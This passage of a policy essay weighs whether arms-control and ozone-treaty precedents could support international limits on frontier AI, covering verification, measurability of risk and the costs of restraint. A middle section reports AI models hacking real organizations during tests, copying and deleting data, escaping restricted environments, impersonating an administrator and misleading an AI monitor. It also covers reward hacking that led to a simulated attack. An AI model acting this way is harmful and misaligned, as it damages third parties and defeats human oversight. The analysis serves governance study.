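CFCs were useful, but no country expected them to decide a war, so the ozone treaty cannot show whether rivals will limit something they consider vital to their security. Nuclear treaties can show this, and Finke describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, as perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on frontier AI. According to Wasil and colleagues, START allowed each country to keep inspectors at certain of the other's facilities around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template for limits on AI.

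The later history is less encouraging. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 while relations were still hostile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is skeptical of arms control in general. It doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical, and it accuses Washington of overlooking violations to preserve agreements.

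Despite their rivalry, Washington and Moscow accepted limits on some of their most valued weapons for much of three decades. Egel and Vaynman, in a 2021 War on the Rocks article, concluded from a range of past cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Hostility does not explain why rivals reach some agreements and fail to reach most others.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

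*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why states refuse inspections that could prove they are complying with an arms agreement. Two rivals that arm against each other could often agree on the same balance of power and save the expense. Fear of secret cheating seems to prevent such agreements, but a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms inspectors can learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show an enemy how to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

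In their model, one state may secretly try to arm while the other tries to detect it. Suppose each attempt costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of success. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than punishment would be. The agreement creates a benefit *S* that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. It always discovers a successful attempt, and it detects an unsuccessful one with probability *τ*. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the agreement deters cheating when

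[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from discovery and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. As an example with invented numbers, let *λ* be 10 percent, *k* be 1 and *S* be 30. The other state must then detect at least 22 percent of unsuccessful attempts if success is worth 100, and at least 59 percent if it is worth 200.

Now suppose that spying alone cannot achieve either rate, and that inspections good enough to raise the detection rate above 40 percent would expose the inspected state to attack. Any detection rate between 22 and 40 percent would then support an agreement if the prize is the smaller one, but no rate would if it is the larger.

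In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no upper limit on inspection, and the two states could reach an agreement however great the temptation to cheat. This conflicts with the common view that states will never limit a technology of very high strategic value. High value matters in the model because it requires closer inspection, which states may find too dangerous.

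The historical cases broadly fit:

- Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a ship that took years to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how far its military stocks had run down.
- Iraq suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him.
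- In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This helped to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

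The missile case is the most useful for AI, because better-designed inspections changed what the two governments could safely accept. However, arming in the model is an expense that both sides would like to avoid, whereas AI also earns money and improves medicine. Limits on AI would therefore save less than limits on missiles and sacrifice more. Most of the benefit *S* would have to come from avoiding danger, so governments that doubted the danger would see little benefit to share.

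### Technology with civilian and military uses

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and they will see more secrets when the technology is everywhere.

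Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, and found the following pattern.

| Are military and civilian uses distinguishable? | Is the technology widely integrated? | Usual prospects for agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Good, with few problems of detection or secrecy | Long-range missiles since about 1970 |
| No | No | Possible with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
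| Yes | Yes | Possible with spying or restricted inspections | Warships, military aircraft |
| No | Yes | Very poor | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

A technology can move from one row to another. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flight. By the early 1970s, it kept military missiles in underground silos and launched larger rockets into space from well-known sites. The United States then stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites moved in the opposite direction as they took on more military and civilian tasks. It became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

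Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the last row, which they call the "dead zone". Signs of a military purpose would be hidden in software, and inspectors who could read that software might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess, but they admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A response at that point could be too late if the damage came from losing control of an AI system.

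Their forecast about AI concerns military applications, and it goes beyond their evidence because they left out technologies that merely support weapons. A cap on every very large training run, whether civilian or military, would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. It would still require access to some of the most valuable facilities in the world and impose the broad economic cost that Koonin and Dasdan emphasize. Negotiators could therefore solve the problem of distinguishability only by asking countries to give up more.

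Politics also affects these deals. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Prospects that look poor on technical grounds can therefore improve, though favorable technology does not guarantee a treaty.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Many researchers think that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history and finds the same objections throughout the field: AI has uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. Many of the works that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency also warn against copying the agency directly.

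Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because it can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, and the history of bold proposals makes it easier to discuss new ones. Failures can also be instructive, such as the Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed after the Second World War that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One lesson drawn in the literature is that China would probably resist an AI treaty that froze an American lead.

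This defense succeeds because it makes a weaker claim, that the analogy can supply useful concepts and warnings without giving any reason to expect a treaty to work. Hatz also selected works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that most of them treat that history as useful.

Another objection is that AI and nuclear weapons confer advantage differently. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position. It compares AI instead to engines or aircraft carriers, whose value rises gradually with their quality. It adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that a few suppliers could withhold. It therefore recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications over an agency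 modeled on nuclear inspections.

If AI's value rises continuously, there is no obvious place to draw a line, and states lose something wherever they draw it. Arms control can still be possible in such cases. The naval treaties between the wars limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers, which the commentary itself cites as an example of gradual value, and START limited the number of nuclear weapons held by countries that already had thousands. This problem is therefore a stronger objection to treaties that stop new countries from acquiring a weapon than to limits between existing rivals.

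Verification may even be easier if AI gives countries a gradual advantage. Coe and Vaynman observe that an agreement to hold a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than an agreement to hold it to none, because a small violation changes less. By the same logic, a country that slightly exceeded a limit on AI would gain only slightly. That would not hold if superintelligence lay just beyond the limit and brought a sudden, decisive lead. The commentary allows for that possibility but calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept.

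### Where the three views part

Supporters of the environmental treaties as precedents, their critics and those who prefer arms control disagree most about AI's strategic value. Koonin thinks the military advantage from AI will eventually break any broad agreement. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that an agreement could survive even a strong temptation to cheat if inspections could detect cheating while staying limited enough not to endanger the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman dispute the size of the advantage, because a state that lost control of its superintelligence would gain nothing.

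They also disagree about whether governments must first reach a consensus on the danger. Chesterman doubts that governments will act together without a crisis. Arms control can begin without a full consensus, because two governments may accept limits to save money or reduce the risk of war without agreeing about every threat. But limits on AI would sacrifice so much economic benefit that leaders would probably need some shared belief in the danger.

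Each view also points to a different kind of agreement. One modeled on the Montreal Protocol would phase out a dangerous activity for good, with trade penalties for outsiders and help for poorer members. One modeled on START would set limits that two rivals inspect closely and have to renew. Koonin would ban a few harmful uses and leave frontier development alone. A START-style agreement could succeed for decades and still lapse, as New START did, with the parties still able to build the restricted systems.

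## Can the danger be measured?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, but they had not yet shown what caused it or established that ozone was declining over the rest of the world. These gaps weaken a contrast drawn by skeptics of the ozone comparison, who point out that scientists could measure the loss of ozone, whereas nobody can observe a loss of control of AI before it happens.

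### What scientists knew about ozone, and when

The warning began as a theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could measure these reactions in a laboratory, and James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the lower atmosphere in 1971. Nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer.

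| Date | Evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | – |
| 1977 | Still no observed loss of ozone | The United States restricts CFCs in spray cans and other non-essential uses |
| March 1985 | – | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, without limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic loss | – |
| 16 September 1987 | Research aircraft are still flying over Antarctica | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
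| End of September 1987 | The expedition's first results implicate chlorine | – |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports a decline beyond Antarctica | – |
| June 1990 | – | The parties agree to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 |

The British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay in Antarctica. Springtime ozone there had fallen by about a third in roughly a decade, and NASA's satellite records confirmed the loss. This did not fit the existing theory, which predicted a slow thinning, mostly at higher altitudes. Some scientists suspected chlorine. Others thought that changed winds were bringing in air with little ozone, or that solar activity was responsible.

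The 1987 expedition could distinguish between these explanations. An aircraft flew from Chile into the ozone hole and measured both ozone and chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. Ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide rose steeply, which winds alone would not have caused. The scientists announced this two weeks after the signing.

Long-range forecasts of ozone loss also kept changing. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the world's ozone. It lowered this estimate to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, shortly before the negotiations began.

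The Montreal Protocol reflects this uncertainty. In its preamble, the parties recognized that certain emissions "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer, and they described their limits as "precautionary measures". They also agreed to review the limits in light of new science in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

American officials could nevertheless quantify the danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency that projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Sunstein grants that such figures were open to dispute and that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. Officials calculated the deaths from a chain of estimates that linked CFCs to chlorine, chlorine to ozone, ozone to ultraviolet light, and ultraviolet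 light to cancer. Scientists could check each link separately, but they have no comparable chain for loss of control of AI.

### How far the science drove the treaty

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, disputes the usual account of the Montreal Protocol, in which governments acted after scientists reached a consensus and presented it publicly. The report that established a worldwide decline in ozone appeared only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol, and its contributors agreed that the decline was real but not on its cause.

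*Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012), an earlier essay, makes the same case from politics. It notes that the United States restricted CFCs in 1977 without evidence of lower ozone, stronger ultraviolet light or harm. Ten years later, the United States pressed for limits while Britain opposed them, citing scientific uncertainty. Commercial interests help explain the difference, since American manufacturers already faced restrictions at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too. The German Greens' arrival in parliament also weakened European resistance.

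The split between Britain and the United States is the best evidence for Grundmann's view, because both governments had access to the same research. It shows that evidence alone does not determine policy, but policy may still depend on having some evidence. Sunstein reports that American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. They would hardly have done so without Molina and Rowland's theory, and Congress would have had no reason to restrict the sprays. Grundmann also accepts that the ozone hole made the problem more urgent and focused policymakers' attention, especially because nobody had expected it.

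The 1988 panel attributed most of the ozone loss over Antarctica to chlorine from human sources, but was less definite about the rest of the world. Two years later, the parties replaced their 50 percent cut with a phase-out. It seems that a plausible theory and an alarming observation were enough for a first agreement, and that stronger evidence helped governments tighten it.

Grundmann also calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear solution and a clear test of success, which in this case was whether the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere returned to its earlier level. Climate change is a "wicked" problem, because people disagree even about what would count as solving it. Governments that want to limit AI have no equivalent of the chlorine level. They can measure the computing power that goes into a model, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same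 amount of computing, and a capable model is not necessarily an uncontrollable one.

### Climate change and pandemics

Scientists have measured climate change for much longer than ozone depletion. They have monitored carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and temperature records began about a century earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the research since 1988, but emissions have still risen.

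Grundmann replies that one crucial number was missing, namely how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In 2013 the IPCC put this between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and Grundmann notes that the problem could look anywhere from minimal to catastrophic within that range. But the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021, and governments' pledges still fall far short of their goals, so uncertainty about the size of the danger was not the main obstacle.

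Scientists can measure a disease outbreak far better than they can predict one. In January 2020 they published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, less than two weeks after China first reported the outbreak to WHO. Many governments took strong measures only in March. Case counts were incomplete, and WHO later estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number that countries had reported as COVID-19 deaths. Still, researchers can use past pandemics to estimate roughly how often pandemics happen. Nobody can estimate the frequency of catastrophic loss of control over AI in this way, because it has never happened.

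People who want to judge that danger rely on incidents and tests, on experts' forecasts, and on theory.

### Incidents in which AI models broke into real systems

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four occurred during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

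| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence against this |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped |
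| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same computer output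 without the history were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless about harm and that their reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. It also regretted making strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim.

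The models acted against their developer's intentions, but the incidents fall short of loss of control because no one tried and failed to stop them. Anthropic found no hidden goals, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done. It also searched about 481 million other records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. They also imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody nevertheless considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took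 unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access. An accidental internet connection therefore cannot explain all of this behavior.

### What tests can show

Tests, unlike incidents, give researchers a rate they can compare across models. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. In ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment 59 percent of the time, Opus 5 did so 15 percent of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

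If newer models really are better behaved, that is evidence against the view that control must get harder as AI improves. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in the real world. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem that does not arise when measuring ozone.

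Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise with both mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning included claims that the model was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI model, had treated them as true.

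Companies combine such evidence into overall judgments. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that serious unknown faults are very unlikely. It lists several ways it could be wrong, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognize tests more often than the company thinks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

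METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. If they are right, the case that the risk is low will weaken as the models become more capable, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

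Much of the relevant evidence is secret. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters because faster progress leaves people less time to notice a problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

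Farman and colleagues, by contrast, published their ozone readings, and scientists in any country could take their own. This difference matters for an agreement between rivals, because the Chinese government has little reason to accept an American company's account of evidence it cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step toward shared measurement because it covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but all four companies are American.

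### Experts' forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before the summer's disclosures. Its contributors judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported wide disagreement about how likely this is.

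Surveys show wide disagreement. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Among respondents asked specifically about such an outcome caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. A disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from all causes combined, so some of the difference probably came from the wording.

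In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with very good records on short-term questions, was about 0.4 percent. The two groups' estimates barely converged after weeks of debate. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections or oil prices may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and the specialists may be more inclined than most people to believe in a danger they work on.

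Some prominent researchers are now far more worried than these medians suggest. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His forecast is useful because it has a deadline. If the three years pass without anything close to a takeover, people will have a reason to trust such warnings less. But governments that want to use the forecast cannot wait for that result.

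These estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, which gives a government reason to investigate it, but they do not establish how large the danger is. The estimates of ozone loss also varied by a factor of four or more within a few years, but they came from published models, so other scientists could rerun the calculations and measure the inputs again. A researcher who reports a 10 percent chance of disaster gives others nothing comparable to check.

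### Theory, and a partial test of it

The theoretical argument that people could lose control of AI has two main steps. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior that scores well, and what scores well may differ from what they want. A capable system that ends up with an unintended aim would usually be more likely to achieve it if nobody could switch the system off, so it would have a reason to resist correction.

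The first step has some experimental support. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more likely to exploit flaws in how researchers score its work, which is called reward hacking. It then tested this variant and eight ordinary models in a simplified simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. The variant carried out the whole simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error from about 26 to 52 percent. None of the ordinary models did so in any run. Cheating on scores may therefore make a model more likely to break other rules.

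Like the laboratory chemistry of the 1970s, this result tests only one step in a longer argument. The evidence for the other steps is much weaker. The researchers had deliberately encouraged the fault, and the simulated attack gave no sign that the model had a goal of avoiding shutdown. The result also doesn't show that a future system could overcome people who were trying to stop it. The ozone theory had better support, but it still missed the chemistry that produced the Antarctic hole and so understated the danger. A theory of AI risk could either understate or overstate the danger.

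### What would change governments' minds

Being able to measure a danger helps governments cooperate, but the climate record shows that it is not enough. It is not strictly necessary either, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss.

Governments probably need more evidence when they have to give up more. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the agency had overstated them by a factor of 170, so officials did not have to settle the science first. Limits on frontier AI would cost far more, and forecasts of the danger range from less than 1 percent to "high". A government could reasonably accept the limits at the high end of that range and refuse them at the low end, so better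 measurement would be worth more for AI than it was for ozone.

An AI equivalent of the ozone hole would probably be an incident in which operators tried for days to stop a system and could not, but the damage stayed limited. Investigators would need enough access to rule out a simple setup error, which was the first explanation for Anthropic's incidents. Otherwise, a government that already wanted to keep building could dismiss the event as one company's carelessness.

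A less dramatic result might also be persuasive. Suppose models from several companies, trained in the ordinary way, resisted shutdown more often as they became more capable, in tests they could not recognize as tests. This would show a relationship between capability and danger, much as the 1987 flights showed one between chlorine and ozone. If the experiments worked on models that anyone can download, Chinese and American scientists could repeat them without trusting each other's companies. If resistance instead stayed rare as capability rose, governments should be less willing to accept costly limits. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's newest models have better test scores, but there have been real incidents that its earlier tests did not predict.

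## What does a state give up by accepting limits?

A government that bans a dangerous product gives up the product's benefits and may also fall behind countries that keep making it. American officials expected neither loss to be large for CFCs. Sunstein reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates, which compare joining the Montreal Protocol with making the same cuts alone.

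| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | Same cuts by the United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The right-hand column shows why the United States had no reason to free ride. Even if every other country had kept using CFCs, the United States would have gained about $65 for each dollar it spent on cutting its own use. It accounted for nearly half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, so its cuts did a lot to protect its own people.

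Sunstein therefore denies that the Montreal Protocol solved a prisoner's dilemma, in which states have reason to free ride. The treaty brought the United States a further $2,202 billion in benefits from other countries' cuts, but American cuts were worth making even if other countries made none. American negotiators proposed a 95 percent cut, the Europeans offered a freeze, and they settled on a 50 percent cut.

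The treaty's design still mattered. A country with 1 percent of the world's CFC use could hardly have affected the ozone layer alone, so it might well have preferred to let others act. Britain wanted to protect its manufacturer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and developing countries expected to use more CFCs as they grew richer. The trade ban and the fund for poorer members gave such countries reasons to join that the United States did not need.

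The estimated benefits also depend on discounting deaths far in the future only slightly, and a different method would have produced a much smaller number. But the benefits exceeded the costs by enough to allow for a large error, and the calculation seems to have mattered inside the government. The budget office doubted that strict controls were worthwhile, the EPA wanted them, and an analysis by the president's economic advisers settled the argument in the EPA's favor.

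### Kyoto, and two replies to Sunstein

The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad deal for the United States whether or not other countries complied. Sunstein uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in 1990 dollars. Compliance would have cost the United States $325 billion, and the benefits to it would have been $12 billion if every country complied and roughly nothing if it acted alone. For the whole world, the costs were at least $217 billion and the benefits $96 billion. By these estimates, the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because developing countries had no emissions caps.

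A global market in emission permits would have let countries pay for cuts wherever they were cheapest. Sunstein reports that this would have lowered the cost to 59 for the world and 91 for the United States. If the benefits stayed the same, the world would have had a net gain, but the United States would still have had a net loss.

The countries that emitted the most also stood to lose the least from warming. The same economists projected that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its GDP, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent. AI is more favorable to cooperation in this respect, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems and an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both countries.

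Sunstein concludes from the ozone and climate treaties that a government will support an agreement if its country would gain from acting alone and gain much more from the agreement, unless well-organized private groups prevent this. The rule explains why the United States led on ozone and held back on climate while Britain did the opposite, so neither country was simply more willing to cooperate.

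Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that such calculations drove American policy on Kyoto. Magraw was a US official for much of the period and remembers no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis. President George W. Bush reportedly told one of Magraw's staff, who had asked in 2001 why he would not sign, that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw instead blames a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration with close ties to the oil industry, and the need for approval by two-thirds of the Senate.

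The dates support Magraw. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto in 1997, three years before Nordhaus and Boyer published their book. Sunstein responds that politicians can sense a bad bargain without a formal calculation. That is plausible, but it makes the rule hard to refute, since almost any refusal could reflect a perceived cost.

In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan accept that governments weigh domestic costs and benefits, but object that Sunstein's figures give too little weight to catastrophes. Those figures come from Nordhaus and Boyer, who converted the chance of losing a quarter of the world's income into a much smaller certain loss and divided it among countries. Orszag and Dinan would rather treat emission cuts as insurance against an extreme outcome.

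This objection matters even more for AI, because nearly all the benefit of limiting frontier AI to prevent loss of control would come from avoiding a catastrophe.

### The size of the AI industry

Scher's comparison of the roughly $10 billion CFC market with Nvidia's $4 trillion value in 2025 needs updating. Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion on 30 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Its shares then lost 26 percent by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). That loss would leave the company worth about $3.6 trillion.

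Share values fell by more than a trillion dollars in four weeks, although no government had given up anything. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, whereas market size normally means one year's sales, so dividing one by the other is a poor way to estimate what a state would sacrifice.

Sales are easier to compare. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centers, more than double the figure a year earlier. At that pace, its data-center sales would total about $430 billion a year, or 43 times the $10 billion Scher gives for the CFC market. If Scher's figure is in late-1980s dollars, adjusting for inflation reduces the ratio to about 15. Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is thirty times larger, which falls between these two ratios.

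These sales are a minimum estimate of current investment in AI, because the buyers must also pay for buildings, electricity, engineers and other companies' chips.

Limiting an industry can cost less than the value of its sales. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in total, only about two years of world CFC sales, because users could switch to other products. Limits on new frontier models would also leave much of the AI business intact, since companies could keep selling access to existing models.

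### Relative advantage

Sales figures also don't include AI's military advantage, which Koonin expects will tempt states to cheat. Armed forces already use AI to analyze intelligence and select targets, so a government that stops improving its systems may fear defeat as well as lost income.

Dasdan illustrates the pressure with the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. The war is weak evidence of what the United States and China would accept in peacetime, because states that are already fighting have little reason to hold back and most drones are far from frontier AI.

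The chip trade is better evidence. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue next quarter assumes no sales of data-center processors to China, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). US export controls are at least part of the reason. The United States has been willing to lose some of these sales to slow a rival, which a government that cared only about national income would not do.

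Two countries could fail to agree on an AI limit that would make both safer if either thought the other would gain more from it. The leader gives up a chance to extend its lead, while the country behind gives up a chance to catch up. Compensation might not help. Orszag and Dinan point out that paying China to cut emissions would make the deal better for China and worse for the United States. The same would be true of paying a country to accept second place in AI.

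### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the fear of falling behind interacts with the fear of catastrophe. In it, two equally advanced states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back.

- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If one builds alone and keeps control, it gains *V* = 10 and the other loses *D* = 10.
- With probability *p*, the builder loses control. Both states then lose *L* = 100, and nobody gains an advantage.
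- If both build, neither gets ahead, but their haste raises the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *p* + *r*.

Suppose the rival holds back. Building is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, and holding back is worth 0. Restraint is better when

*p* > *V*/(*V* + *L*) = 10/110, or about 9 percent.

If the rival builds, a state can no longer avoid the danger by holding back. It faces the same probability of catastrophe and also falls behind, for an average result of −(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL*. If it joins the race, it avoids falling behind but adds to the danger, for a result of −(*p* + *r*)*L*. Restraint is now better only when

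*r* > (1 − *p*)*D*/*L*.

If *p* is 20 percent, restraint is the better choice only if joining the race adds more than 8 percentage points to the risk. The following table shows the result of each choice for three combinations of *p* and *r*.

| *p* | *r* | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | Hold back: 0; build: 4.5 | Hold back: −14.5; build: −10 | Builds, whatever the rival does |
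| 20% | 5 points | Hold back: 0; build: −12 | Hold back: −28; build: −25 | Does what it expects the rival to do |
| 20% | 10 points | Hold back: 0; build: −12 | Hold back: −28; build: −30 | Holds back, whatever the rival does |

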